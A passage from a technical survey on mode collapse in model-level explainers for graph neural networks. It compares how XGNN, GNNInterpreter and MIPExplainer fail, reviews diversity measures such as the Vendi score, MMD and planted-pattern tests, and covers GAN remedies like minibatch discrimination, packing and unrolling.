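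The rule is incomplete. Acceptance ranged from 55% to 88% among wrong motifs that all satisfy it, so the classifier must also respond to something else. Wang and Shen ran a similar test for Complete-4, a motif of four nodes all joined to one another, and guessed that every node needs three neighbours of different colours. The classifier accepted six of the seven wrong motifs about 60% of the time, but accepted the seventh in only 2 of 5,000 graphs. Neither test included motifs that break the proposed rule, so the tests don't show how much either rule matters. Ordinary random graphs had an average probability of 0.000 for both classes, so the classifier doesn't accept everything.

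Vasilcoiu and colleagues could not reproduce the House-X result. Their graphs also reached a probability of 1 but were much larger than the originals, and the team couldn't extract a rule from them.

### Searches that never get beyond the start

Han Xuanyuan and colleagues, who analysed hidden units, also ran XGNN on IMDB-Binary, a set of networks linking actors who have appeared together, classified by film genre. For the "action" class, XGNN never produced a graph larger than a single node. For "romance", it never produced a graph that scored above 0.8, even after thorough tuning. It also returned a single node for a class of question-and-answer threads from Reddit.

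XGNN undoes steps that have a negative reward, which could explain why it returns single nodes. Suppose a two-node graph has a probability of 0.2 for the class, and its trial completions average 0.6. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and no broken rules, the reward is $(0.2 - 0.5) + (0.6 - 0.5) = -0.2$. The program removes the edge and goes back to one node, even though adding to the two-node graph could lead to better graphs.

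Neither IMDB result demonstrates mode collapse. The single node is a degenerate output, and for "romance" the search failed to reach a high score. But a user who sees only a single node cannot discover that almost every active hidden unit in the same classifier responds to how many neighbours a node has, or that one strong indicator of "action" detects nodes with at most seven neighbours.

The two-node graphs on Is_Acyclic are a similar case. The classifier gave them a probability of only 0.076 for the cyclic class, so XGNN had found no high-scoring graph for that class. Yuan and colleagues had obtained graphs with cycles on the same dataset, but their classifier averaged the node features, whereas Wang and Shen's kept only the largest value of each feature. Both reports of failure come from researchers presenting a rival method, but they describe the same problem on different datasets.

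### Running the search again

Wang and Shen acknowledge that a classifier may use several features to recognize one class. They suggest rerunning GNNInterpreter from new random starting values, and their appendix shows several graphs for each class, all with a probability of 1. Each class therefore has more than one top-scoring graph, but two such graphs can differ only by an edge that doesn't affect the classifier's output. Wang and Shen don't report how similar the graphs are, how many runs they needed or how many separate patterns they found.

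Restarts are quick. A MUTAG run took Wang and Shen 12 seconds, so the 59 runs needed for a 95% chance of finding a pattern that 5% of runs reach would take about 12 minutes. But many runs fail. Vasilcoiu and colleagues trained 100 interpreters per class, each from a different seed, and drew 1,000 graphs from each. They called a run good if its graphs had an average probability of at least 0.9, and bad if they were empty or had a probability below 0.1.

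| Class | Average probability, Wang and Shen | Average over 100 runs, Vasilcoiu and colleagues | Good runs | Bad runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenic | 1.000 | 0.999 | 100% | 0% |
| Non-mutagenic | 1.000 | 0.943 | 87% | 0% |
| Acyclic (coloured edges) | 1.000 | 0.525 | 37% | 40% |
| House-X | 0.999 | 0.276 | 11% | 63% |
| Complete-4 | 1.000 | 0.077 | 6% | 91% |
| Star | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% | 0% |

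*GIN-Graph* also reports that GNNInterpreter produced no valid graph for the acyclic class. For House-X, only about one run in nine is good. If a pattern appears in 5% of the good runs, it appears in 0.55% of all runs, and it would take about 540 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Vasilcoiu and colleagues measured 19 seconds per run for this dataset, so 540 runs would take nearly three hours for one class.

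The success rates measure how often a run reaches a high score, not whether the successful runs produce similar graphs. All 100 mutagenic runs could have found the same molecule or 100 different ones. Showing only one run hides whatever variety the restarts produced. Vasilcoiu and colleagues displayed graphs with a probability of 1 where they could, and otherwise graphs from the best of the 100 runs. Picking the best run is reasonable for testing whether the method can work, but a user looking for missed patterns would need to compare all the good runs.

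## How collapse is detected

To detect collapse, a measure has to compare an explainer's outputs with one another, with real inputs or with a list of known patterns. Class probability, novelty and validity (the share of outputs that obey the rules of chemistry) check each output separately, so all three can be perfect even if the explainer returns the same molecule 1,000 times.

### Counting distinct outputs

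The simplest measure divides the number of distinct outputs by the total number. With graphs, a program first has to remove copies that differ only in how their nodes are numbered, because renumbering can change the adjacency matrix. Gaines, Zhu and Bi (2025), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks with mixed-integer programming*, note that a star of $n$ nodes has $n$ different matrices, since the central node can have any number, while a complete graph of identical nodes has only one. If a program compared raw matrices, an explainer that always returned the same eight-node star could appear to produce eight different graphs.

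The result also depends on the sample size. An explainer with 50 possible outputs can score up to 50% on a sample of 100, but at most 5% on a sample of 1,000.

A low share of distinct outputs in a modest sample is good evidence of repetition, but a high share is weak evidence of variety, because outputs with only trivial differences still count as distinct. A thousand molecules that each have one nitro group and a different carbon tail would score 100%, though they all show the same pattern.

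### Mean distance and the effective number

A graded measure gives less credit for trivial differences. The graph edit distance between two graphs is the smallest number of changes (inserting, deleting or replacing a node or edge) that turns one into the other. Averaging it over all pairs of outputs gives the mean pairwise distance. Larger graphs tend to be further apart, so comparing explainers requires graphs of similar size or a distance that adjusts for size.

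The mean dissimilarity between pairs of outputs can be high even when many outputs are near-copies of each other. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) compared 2,500 molecules from each of several generators. The field's standard measure, which averages the dissimilarity between pairs based on the chemical fragments they share, ranked a hidden Markov model among the most diverse generators, although it had produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. The mean stayed high because two molecules picked at random usually came from different clusters.

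Mean dissimilarity can rank a set full of copies above a set with none. Suppose one set contains 100 different molecules, each with a similarity of 0.1 to every other, and a second set contains ten copies each of ten wholly dissimilar molecules. If each molecule's similarity to itself is counted, as in the formula that Friedman and Dieng use, the mean dissimilarity is 0.891 for the first set and 0.900 for the second.

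Friedman and Dieng propose the Vendi score instead. Choose a function $k$ that gives the similarity of two outputs, with a value of 1 for identical ones. Put the similarities of all $n$ outputs in a matrix $K$, and let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$, which add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$VS = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

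The function must be positive semidefinite, which guarantees that no eigenvalue is negative. Similarities derived from edit distances don't always meet this condition.

The formula is easiest to follow when the outputs form groups of copies and the groups have nothing in common. Each group then contributes one eigenvalue, equal to its share of the outputs, and all the other eigenvalues are zero. Suppose an explainer returns 90 copies of a nitro molecule, 8 of a fused-ring molecule and 2 of an iodine chain, and treat the three as wholly dissimilar. The eigenvalues are 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, so

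$$VS = \exp(0.095 + 0.202 + 0.078) = \exp(0.375) \approx 1.46$$

According to *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025), a set with a score of $v$ is as diverse as $v$ completely dissimilar items. The 100 outputs are therefore about as diverse as one and a half completely dissimilar ones. In the earlier comparison, the 100 mildly similar molecules score 85 and the ten groups of copies score 10. The Vendi score also keeps growing when the mean dissimilarity levels off. Going from 10 to 20 equally common, completely dissimilar types raises the mean only from 0.90 to 0.95, but doubles the Vendi score.

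Does a score of 1.46 mean that the explainer has collapsed? All three patterns appear somewhere among the 100 outputs. But a user who looks at ten random outputs has about an 80% chance of not seeing the iodine chain. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) defines a family of scores that differ in how much weight they give to rare types. The family has a parameter $q$, the order, and the score falls as $q$ rises. For the 100 outputs:

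| Order $q$ | Effective number | How it treats the types |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Counts every type equally |
| 1 | 1.46 | The usual Vendi score |
| 2 | 1.22 | Gives more weight to common types |
| ∞ | 1.11 | Depends only on the most common type |

The order-0 score is the closest to coverage, but it works only if someone has already sorted the outputs into types. With graded similarities, nearly every eigenvalue is slightly above zero, so the score is close to the number of outputs.

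A single number also can't show what is wrong with a set. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) separates variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items divide among them) and disparity (how different the categories are). The 100 outputs have a variety of three, high disparity and poor balance. Su and colleagues tested 21 measures on simulated vectors and on Wikipedia texts, changing one component at a time. Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three components. Graph entropy, which links the items into a graph and summarises its structure, did best overall. Su and colleagues did not test any measure on sets of graphs or on explainers, so the ranking may not hold there.

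### What counts as similar

All of these measures except the first need a definition of similarity, and the definition chosen can change whether a measure detects collapse. For example, an explainer might return 100 molecules, each with a different carbon tail, of which 90 have a nitro group and 10 have fused rings.

| Similarity of two molecules | Vendi score |
|---|---|
| 1 if they are the same graph, otherwise 0 | 100 |
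| 0.5 if they share the motif but are different graphs | 22.5 |
| 1 if they share the motif, otherwise 0 | 1.38 |

The set is as diverse as possible under the first definition and nearly collapsed under the last. Scores differ less between definitions in a published example. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reports an order-2 score of 12.0 for the designs of 73 websites when it compares whole pages, and 16.3 when it compares only the shallowest crop.

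For an explainer, the similarity measure should ignore features the classifier doesn't use. The last definition in the table fits this best, but applying it requires already knowing the motifs. The classifier's embeddings are an obvious substitute, but the final layer may give nitro groups and fused rings almost the same vector because both lead to the same label. The two patterns would then count as one. Earlier layers are more likely to distinguish them, but would probably distinguish the tails too. Computing the score at several layers would at least show how much the result depends on the choice of layer.

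Measures that rely on class labels, which are common in research on GANs, don't work for an explainer that generates inputs for a single class. One standard GAN test uses StackedMNIST, a set of images that each combine three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 classes. A classifier labels the generated images, and the tester counts the distinct labels. Two GANs in Friedman and Dieng's comparison both reached 1,000, so neither had lost a mode. The Vendi score, computed from the same classifier's probabilities, was 747 for one, 867 for the other and 944 for the real images, differences that the label count had missed. But an explainer for the mutagenic class should produce only inputs with the label "mutagenic", so the label count would be 1 and the Vendi score based on class probabilities would be close to 1, however varied the molecules were.

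Random noise also gets a high Vendi score, as Friedman and Dieng warn, so an explainer should pass a check on class score and realism before its diversity counts. Researchers often estimate the score's uncertainty by resampling their data with replacement, but *One Tool, One Taste?* points out that the resulting duplicates lower the score. It also reports intervals from subsamples drawn without replacement.

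### Duplicates in a small sample

*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) gives a test that can estimate how many different outputs an explainer is able to produce. The test draws $s$ outputs, a program picks out the 20 or so most similar pairs, and a person checks those pairs for duplicates by eye. If samples of size $s$ often contain a duplicate, the generator probably has only about $s^2$ different outputs. The same reasoning explains why a group of 23 people has about an even chance of containing two with the same birthday, although there are 365 possible days.

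If $N$ outputs are equally likely, the chance of at least one duplicate in a sample of $s$ outputs is about $1 - \exp(-s^2/2N)$. This chance reaches 50% when $s$ is about $1.18\sqrt{N}$, so at that sample size $s^2$ estimates $N$ to the right order of magnitude but is somewhat too high. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) found duplicates in more than half of its batches of 250 faces and put the number of distinct faces at about 60,000. The formula gives about 45,000 or fewer.

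Outputs are seldom equally likely, so the test can greatly underestimate how many different ones there are. If one image has a probability of 10% and the rest is spread over millions of others, a sample of 20 contains that image at least twice about 61% of the time, and the test would suggest only around 400 different images. The 2017 paper argues that putting so much probability on one image is itself a failure. This is only partly right for explainers, because a user who draws a few hundred outputs may still see every important pattern.

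*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) raises another problem, that generated images vary continuously and so never match exactly. Someone has to decide which images are close enough to count as duplicates. Small graphs are easier to compare because a program can check whether two are identical. But exact matching misses the 1,000 nitro molecules with different tails, so a test for repeated patterns also needs a looser definition of a duplicate.

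### Comparing outputs with real inputs

None of the measures described so far can detect a missing pattern. An explainer that alternates between nitro groups and iodine chains gets a Vendi score of 2 even if 30% of the class has fused rings. Precision and recall, which Friedman and Dieng use for image generators, compare the outputs with a reference set. Precision is the share of outputs that resemble the reference set, and recall is the share of the reference set that the outputs cover.

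For an explainer, the reference set should be the real inputs that the classifier assigns to the class. If 70% of these contain nitro groups and 30% contain fused rings, an explainer that returns only realistic nitro molecules could have a precision of 1 and a recall of at most 0.7. The lower recall correctly reflects the part of the class it has missed. Both measures require choosing an embedding and deciding how close two items must be in it to count as alike.

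Recall does not depend on how often each part of the reference set appears among the outputs. Friedman and Dieng tested three generators on photographs of cats. The one with the highest precision (0.63) and recall (0.52) had the lowest Vendi score, 13.1, compared with 13.6 and 14.9 for the others. They suggest that this generator may produce many near-duplicates.

Recall is also unfairly low for an explainer that returns bare motifs. A nitro group by itself looks unlike any complete molecule, so it might cover none of them. Counting the molecules that *contain* the returned motif avoids this problem, but a single carbon atom would then cover almost the whole class. A returned pattern should therefore count only if it also affects the class score.

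Maximum mean discrepancy compares two whole distributions. If $x$ and $x'$ are real inputs and $y$ and $y'$ are generated ones, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

The discrepancy between two distributions is zero when they match. According to Gaines and colleagues, GDM, an explainer for graphs, is trained to minimise this discrepancy between the embeddings of its explanations and those of the training graphs.

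The measure has a serious weakness as a test for collapse, because it can be low even when an explainer misses every rare pattern. If $k$ is 1 for the same pattern and 0 otherwise, the formula reduces to the sum of the squared differences between the real and generated shares. In the example with nitro groups and fused rings, an explainer that returns only nitro molecules has a squared discrepancy of $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.18$. If the real shares were 98% and 2% instead, leaving out the rare pattern would give only $0.02^2 + 0.02^2 = 0.0008$. Showing it in 10% of the outputs would help a user more, but would give $0.08^2 + 0.08^2 = 0.0128$, 16 times as much.

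### Planting the patterns

An experimenter can test for collapse much more directly by putting known patterns into the data and checking which of them the explainer returns. Friedman and Dieng used labelled images and texts in this way to test the measures themselves. They removed classes from a sample and found that the Vendi score tracked the number of remaining classes more closely than mean dissimilarity did.

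Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, include a planted test in AIM, a framework of ten measures. They designed it for GNNs with built-in explanations, such as networks that learn a set of small graphs and compare every input with them. The formula works for any explainer that returns graphs, though. Let $E_1, \dots, E_k$ be the true patterns, $H_1, \dots, H_m$ the explanations and $d$ the edit distance, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The error is

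$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\min_{i}\, d(H_i, E_j)$$

The formula measures the distance from each true pattern to its nearest explanation, then averages these distances. Suppose there are two patterns, 0.6 apart, and every explanation is an exact copy of the first. The distances are 0 and 0.6, so the error is 0.3. Averaging the distance from each explanation to its nearest true pattern would give an error of 0. The main advantage of averaging over patterns instead of explanations is that it detects this kind of collapse.

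An error of 0.3 seems small for an explainer that missed half the patterns. Proszewska and Siddharth report 1 minus the error, which would be 0.7 here. On BA2, the dataset of rings and houses, the three existing networks they tested scored between 0.68 and 0.80. A network could score 0.80 by coming within 0.2 of both patterns, or by finding one exactly and missing the other by 0.4. Only the second case is collapse, so a report should give the distance for each pattern, or at least the largest.

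The planted patterns also need to be far enough apart. The ring and the house in BA2 differ by only one edge. If the scaling divides by the total number of nodes and edges in both graphs, they are 1/21 apart, and a network that returned only rings would score about 0.98.

This error averages the distance from each true pattern to its nearest explanation, so extra explanations can never make it worse. A thousand random small graphs could score well because they would include something close to most simple motifs. Also averaging the distance from each explanation to its nearest true pattern would penalise the irrelevant graphs. The two averages are analogous to recall and precision, respectively.

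AIM measures redundancy separately. It scores every graph in the dataset for its similarity to each of two explanations of the same network, then computes the rank correlation between the two lists of scores. A high correlation suggests that the explanations represent the same pattern even if they look different. Proszewska and Siddharth found considerable redundancy in the networks they tested. The measure could mislead if two separate motifs tend to occur in the same molecules, because their scores would also be correlated.

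If the classifier didn't learn the planted pattern, as with House-X, an explainer could be penalized for correctly reporting what the classifier learned instead. The experimenter should therefore first insert each planted pattern into neutral graphs, and count only the patterns that raise the class score.

### Is variation between runs a defect?

Under AIM, explainers also score better for being consistent. One of its measures runs an explainer twice on the same prediction and checks how much the highlighted nodes overlap. Gaines and colleagues also want explanations for a whole class to be consistent, which conflicts with the search for diversity. They measure stability as the mean edit distance between the graphs from repeated runs, where lower is better. A test for collapse that pools the same graphs would treat that distance as a measure of diversity, so a higher value would be better.

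Gaines and colleagues argue that a good explanation must be stable, though stability alone isn't sufficient. Their reason is that most explainers use random optimisation, which may stop far from the best solution. If five runs return five different graphs, the user doesn't know how close any of them came to the optimum, and so can't tell whether they contain what the objective was designed to find. There is also no agreed measure of quality for choosing among them.

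Their own explainer, MIPExplainer, uses mixed-integer programming, a way of optimising over variables of which some must be whole numbers. It works as follows:

1. The user fixes the number of nodes. Each possible edge becomes a variable that must be 0 or 1.
2. Every layer of the GNN becomes a set of linear constraints. A layer multiplies edges by node features, which isn't linear, so a new variable $e$ replaces each product $ax$ of an edge $a$ and a feature $x$. With $M$ as a bound on the size of $x$, the constraints $-Ma \le e \le Ma$ and $x - M(1-a) \le e \le x + M(1-a)$ force $e$ to be 0 when $a = 0$ and $x$ when $a = 1$.
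3. The solver first allows fractional edges. This easier problem has a solution at least as good as the best real graph, so it gives an upper bound.
4. The solver picks a fractional variable and splits the problem in two, for example with that edge absent in one half and present in the other. It repeats this and drops any branch whose upper bound is no better than the best graph found so far.
5. When no branches remain, the best graph found is provably optimal.

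The objective is the logit of the target class minus the highest logit of any other class. Gaines and colleagues justify this with a classifier trained to tell stars from wheels (a wheel is a star whose outer nodes also form a ring). The classifier labelled every training graph correctly, but the graph with the highest "wheel" logit was a star, and its "star" logit was higher still. An explainer that maximised only the wheel logit could therefore consistently return a star as its explanation of wheels.

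Six explainers were run five times on each of 14 classes, with graphs of 5, 6, 7 and 8 nodes. The table gives the mean edit distance between runs for some of the classes. PAGE, the fourth explainer shown, looks for subgraphs shared by a class's training graphs. NCI1 is a set of molecules tested for their effect on lung tumour cells.

| Class | MIPExplainer | GNNInterpreter | XGNN | PAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
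| Star | 0.0 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Wheel | 0.75 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Cyclic | 0.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Acyclic | 0.15 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Mutagenic | 0.0 | 8.1 | 7.8 | 0.8 |
| Non-mutagenic | 3.1 | 7.8 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| NCI1, active | 8.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 3.7 |

The average difference between MIPExplainer's runs was exactly zero for eight of the 14 classes. Gaines and colleagues write that another method was more stable only on NCI1, but their figures show that PAGE was more stable on three other classes: acyclic, non-mutagenic and the "romance" class of film networks. Stability also varied with graph size, which the averages don't show. For non-mutagenic molecules, MIPExplainer was perfectly stable at five and six nodes, but at eight nodes, where it hit the two-hour time limit, its runs differed by 9.6 edits, about the same as GNNInterpreter's 9.5.

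For the cyclic class, the stable runs always returned a complete graph, in which every node is connected to every other. For the mutagenic class, they returned a complete graph of carbon atoms. In the eight-node version, each carbon has seven neighbours, although carbon forms at most four bonds. These outputs are degenerate, and the solver proved that the cyclic ones were optimal. PAGE was perfectly stable on stars because it kept returning a structure that occurs in all the classes.

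Variation between runs can come from a failed search or from a class with several good explanations. The stability figure is similar in both cases, but scoring the graphs with the classifier distinguishes them. XGNN's runs differed by 3.2 edits for the cyclic class and 2.8 for the acyclic class. At eight nodes, its graphs for the cyclic class had average logits of 7.6 for "cyclic" and −8.8 for "acyclic", so the classifier was practically certain of the intended class, and the runs had found different successful explanations. Its graphs for the acyclic class had logits of 6.4 for "cyclic" and −7.4 for "acyclic", so that search had failed. Gaines and colleagues had raised XGNN's reward for adding edges because it otherwise often stopped at one node, and this change may have encouraged cycles.

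The argument about trust holds for the acyclic class but not for the cyclic one. Stability isn't necessary when the class has several patterns and each run returns only one, because a user learns more by pooling the runs than from a provable optimum that is always the same.

### A stable set of different explanations

The two demands no longer conflict if each run returns a set. The members should differ from one another, while the set should stay the same from run to run. The distance between two sets is the average distance from each member of either set to the nearest member of the other. In the following table, each run returns two graphs, and any two of A, B, C and D are a distance of 1 apart.

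| First run | Second run | Distance within a run | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | A, A | 0 | 0 |
| A, A | B, B | 0 | 1 |
| A, B | A, B | 1 | 0 |
| A, B | C, D | 1 | 1 |

The first explainer has collapsed, and the second collapses onto a different pattern each time. The first would score better on the stability measure of Gaines and colleagues. Measuring both distances shows that the third is the best. The fourth needs a further check, because C and D may be either two more real patterns or junk from a failed search.

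An explainer can do well on both distances and still be useless. For example, one that always returned a complete graph and a single node would match the third row. To be useful, an explainer's outputs also need to score well, resemble real inputs and cover the class.

The proposal works less well for classes with many patterns. Suppose a class has 50 equally common patterns and each run returns ten of them at random. Two runs will share only two patterns on average, so the explainer will look unstable even though every output is correct. Larger sets solve this, but a random sampler needs about 225 draws on average to produce all 50 patterns. Choosing the ten by a fixed rule, such as those that cover the most real inputs, would also make the set repeatable, but it would leave out the same 40 patterns every time.

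MIPExplainer could in principle produce a diverse set of explanations. Some of the remaining variation in its output arises because several graphs tie for the best score. Returning all of them would remove that variation, but they tend to be very similar, so they would add little diversity. Gaines and colleagues also describe a version that optimises two graphs together and requires them to differ by less than a set amount, to find small changes that have a large effect on the prediction. Requiring the graphs instead to differ by more than a set amount, and both to score highly, would make the solver look for a second pattern. This could take too long, since a single eight-node graph for the mutagenic class already took nearly two hours on average.

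## Remedies developed for generative models

The term "mode collapse" comes from research on generative adversarial networks (GANs). Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced these networks in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) and warned that a generator trained too long against an unchanged discriminator may turn many random codes into the same output. They called this "the Helvetica scenario". In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), Goodfellow uses both names and writes that complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common, for example when many images share a colour scheme or show the same dog from different angles.

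Most GAN remedies change the discriminator or how the generator trains against it. An explainer can't change the classifier it is explaining, so using these remedies usually requires adding a discriminator. Other methods are designed to find many high-scoring outputs and don't need a discriminator.

### How a generator moves from mode to mode

Training adjusts the discriminator $D$ to raise the following quantity and the generator $G$ to lower it:

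$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $z$ is a random code and $D(x)$ is the estimated probability that $x$ is real. If $p_g$ is the generator's distribution, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

Suppose the real data are half zeros and half ones, and the generator produces only zeros. The best discriminator gives zeros a probability of $0.5/1.5 = 0.33$ of being real and ones a probability of 1. The generator does best against that discriminator by switching entirely to ones. The discriminator then adapts, the two probabilities swap, and the generator switches back. With an even mixture, both probabilities would be 0.5 and the generator would gain nothing by changing, but updates that treat the discriminator as fixed can overshoot that mixture every time.

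In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) trained an ordinary GAN on data from eight clusters arranged in a ring. Its generator cycled around the ring and never put much probability on more than one cluster at a time.

In theory the cycle should end. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the generator comes to match the data if both networks can represent any function and the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. But real discriminators have a limited size, and *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* cites a theoretical result that, with such a discriminator, the objective can approach its optimum even if the generator has very few distinct outputs.

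*Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) shows that a generator facing a fixed discriminator $D$ can do no better than always produce the output that $D$ rates highest. The same holds for a fixed class score. In a GAN, the discriminator eventually lowers its rating of that output. A classifier keeps giving it the same score, so an explainer that relies on the classifier alone keeps producing it instead of cycling between outputs.

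### Judging several outputs together

An ordinary discriminator rates each output separately and so can't detect that a batch contains 100 copies. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, explain that similar outputs then get similar gradients and all move towards the same point. Their remedy, minibatch discrimination, tells the discriminator how close each input is to the rest of its batch. Trained weights turn the features of input $i$ into a matrix $M_i$, and each row $b$ gives one number:

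$$o(x_i)_b = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\big(-\lVert M_{i,b} - M_{j,b} \rVert_1\big)$$

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. For 100 identical outputs, every term is 1, so the total is 100. For 100 widely separated outputs, only an output's comparison with itself contributes much, so the total is close to 1. The discriminator also gets these totals for batches of real data, so it can learn how much similarity is normal. This offers one answer to how far apart optimised images should be, which researchers had left open.

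Salimans and colleagues' main result on digits concerns realism more than variety. Annotators who tried to tell generated digits from real ones were right in 52.4% of 2,000 votes, when guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. If they judged the digits one at a time, a generator that drew the same realistic 7 every time might have done equally well.

Lin and colleagues propose a simpler remedy in *PacGAN*. They join several samples into a pack and have the discriminator decide whether the whole pack is real or generated. The two generators from their definition of mode collapse show why this helps. The table gives the total variation distance between packs of numbers drawn from the target and packs of generated numbers.

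| Samples per pack | Generator that misses a fifth of the range | Generator that covers everything unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.34 |

A perfect discriminator that judges single samples can't distinguish a generator that misses a fifth of the target from the target any better than it can one that covers the target unevenly. When it judges packs of five samples, the missing fifth is much easier to detect than the uneven coverage, so training pushes the generator harder to fill the gap. On StackedMNIST, which has 1,000 digit combinations, Lin and colleagues report that a standard GAN produced 99 modes and one with packs of two produced all 1,000.

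### Training against the discriminator's next steps

Metz and colleagues instead change the generator's training, using a method they call unrolling. Before each generator update, they compute the discriminator's next $K$ training steps, score the generator against the resulting discriminator, and run the gradient back through all $K$ steps. In the example with zeros and ones, the gradient then reflects that ones will lose their high rating once the generator switches to them. With ten steps, the generator quickly spread over all eight clusters of the ring.

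They also counted modes on StackedMNIST, using discriminators a quarter and half the size of the generator.

| Unrolling steps | Modes found, quarter-size discriminator | Modes found, half-size discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 628 |
| 1 | 65 | 524 |
| 5 | 236 | 732 |
| 10 | 327 | 817 |

Ten steps of unrolling raised the mode count with both discriminator sizes, though with the larger discriminator a single step gave a lower count than none (standard errors of 56 and 141 modes, respectively). Doubling the discriminator's size without unrolling raised the count more than ten steps of unrolling did with the smaller one. The mode count therefore depends on the architecture as well as the remedy.

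Unrolling can't help an explainer that uses only the classifier. The classifier is not updated while the explainer trains, so looking ahead $K$ updates gives the same score as the current one.

### The Wasserstein loss

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) changed the quantity that training minimises to the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement of probability (amount times distance) needed to turn one distribution into another. If 70% of the real data lie at position 0 and 30% at position $d$, a generator that produces only 0 is at a Wasserstein distance of $0.3d$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the original loss minimises when the discriminator is optimal, is the same for $d = 1$ and $d = 100$, so it doesn't indicate which way the missing probability should move.

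The distance can be estimated with a critic, a network that outputs any number instead of a probability but whose slope must never exceed 1. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, enforce the limit with a gradient penalty, so that the critic minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[D(\tilde{x})] - \mathbb{E}[D(x)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\lVert \nabla_{\hat{x}} D(\hat{x}) \rVert_2 - 1)^2\big]$$

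where $x$ is real, $\tilde{x}$ is generated, $\hat{x}$ is a random point on the line between the two, and $\lambda$ is 10. They trained 200 randomly chosen architectures on small ImageNet pictures with both losses. On the Inception score, which rewards recognisable and varied images, 147 architectures reached 5.0 only with the new loss, and none did so only with the old one. This is strong evidence of more reliable training, but it isn't a count of modes.

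Dropping a rare mode still increases the new loss only slightly. If only 2% of the data lie at $d$, missing them adds $0.02d$ to the loss. In his tutorial, Goodfellow also doubts that the Jensen–Shannon divergence causes collapse, because GANs designed to minimise other divergences have the same problem.

*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2018) tested the newer losses by comparing seven GANs, including the Wasserstein version with and without the gradient penalty, with the same tuning budget for each. With enough tuning and random restarts, most reached similar scores, and none consistently beat a GAN with the loss that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended in 2014. This doesn't contradict the result with 200 architectures, since a loss can work in more settings without giving better results in the best one. The comparison left out minibatch discrimination, packing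 and unrolling, so the evidence for those methods comes mostly from their developers' own experiments.

### What an explainer can borrow

All four remedies need real inputs, which an explainer often has. For example, GNNInterpreter already uses the training graphs to compute its class average. Unlabelled inputs that the classifier assigns to the class would also work. But there may be few real inputs, and a discriminator trained on MUTAG's 125 mutagenic molecules could memorise them. It would also give low scores to patterns that the classifier responds to but that don't occur in the data, such as the iodine chain in the earlier example.

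*GIN-Graph*, the GAN-based explainer, is the nearest thing to a trial. No published model-level explainer appears to have used minibatch discrimination, packing or unrolling.

Another technique from Salimans and colleagues, feature matching, may be easier to transfer. It trains the generator to minimise

$$\big\lVert \mathbb{E}[\psi(x)] - \mathbb{E}[\psi(G(z))] \big\rVert_2^2$$

where $\psi$ is a hidden layer of the discriminator. An explainer could use a hidden layer of the classifier instead. GNNInterpreter compares each graph with the class average, whereas this formula compares the average of a whole batch with it. If 70% of a class has the embedding $(1, 0)$ and 30% has $(0, 1)$, a batch of only the majority kind gets a penalty of 0.18, and a batch in the right proportions gets none. A batch of identical hybrids with the embedding $(0.7, 0.3)$ also gets no penalty, so matching the averages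 isn't enough by itself. GDM, which matches whole distributions of embeddings, is a stricter version of the same idea.

### Keeping the best output of each kind

Quality-diversity search aims for the best example of each of many kinds, not the best example overall. Mouret and Clune (2015) describe its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*:

1. Choose a few features that describe an output, and divide their possible values into cells.
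2. Generate some random outputs, and store the best one in each cell.
3. Pick a stored output at random and change it slightly.
4. Put the result in its own cell if that cell is empty or holds something with a lower score.
5. Repeat the last two steps.

Nguyen and colleagues used this algorithm to evolve their unrecognisable images in 2014. The cells were the classifier's 1,000 classes, and each new image was compared with the current best in every class, so an altered copy of the best "lizard" could become the best "remote control". This guarantees variety between classes but not within one, because each class keeps a single image.

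To explain one class, the cells would have to describe something else. For the mutagenic class, they could be defined by the number of nitro groups, from 0 to 4, and the number of fused rings, from 0 to 4, which makes 25 cells. A high score in the cell with three rings and no nitro groups would show that rings alone are enough for the classifier to predict the class. A high score in the cell with neither would show that the classifier responds to something the user hadn't listed, perhaps the iodine chain. If there were two such patterns, both would fall in that cell and only one would be kept.

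The search needs no real data, but someone has to choose the features, and without a realism check the cells may fill with absurd molecules. Apart from the 2014 work that evolved images, no published model-level explainer appears to have used this search.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

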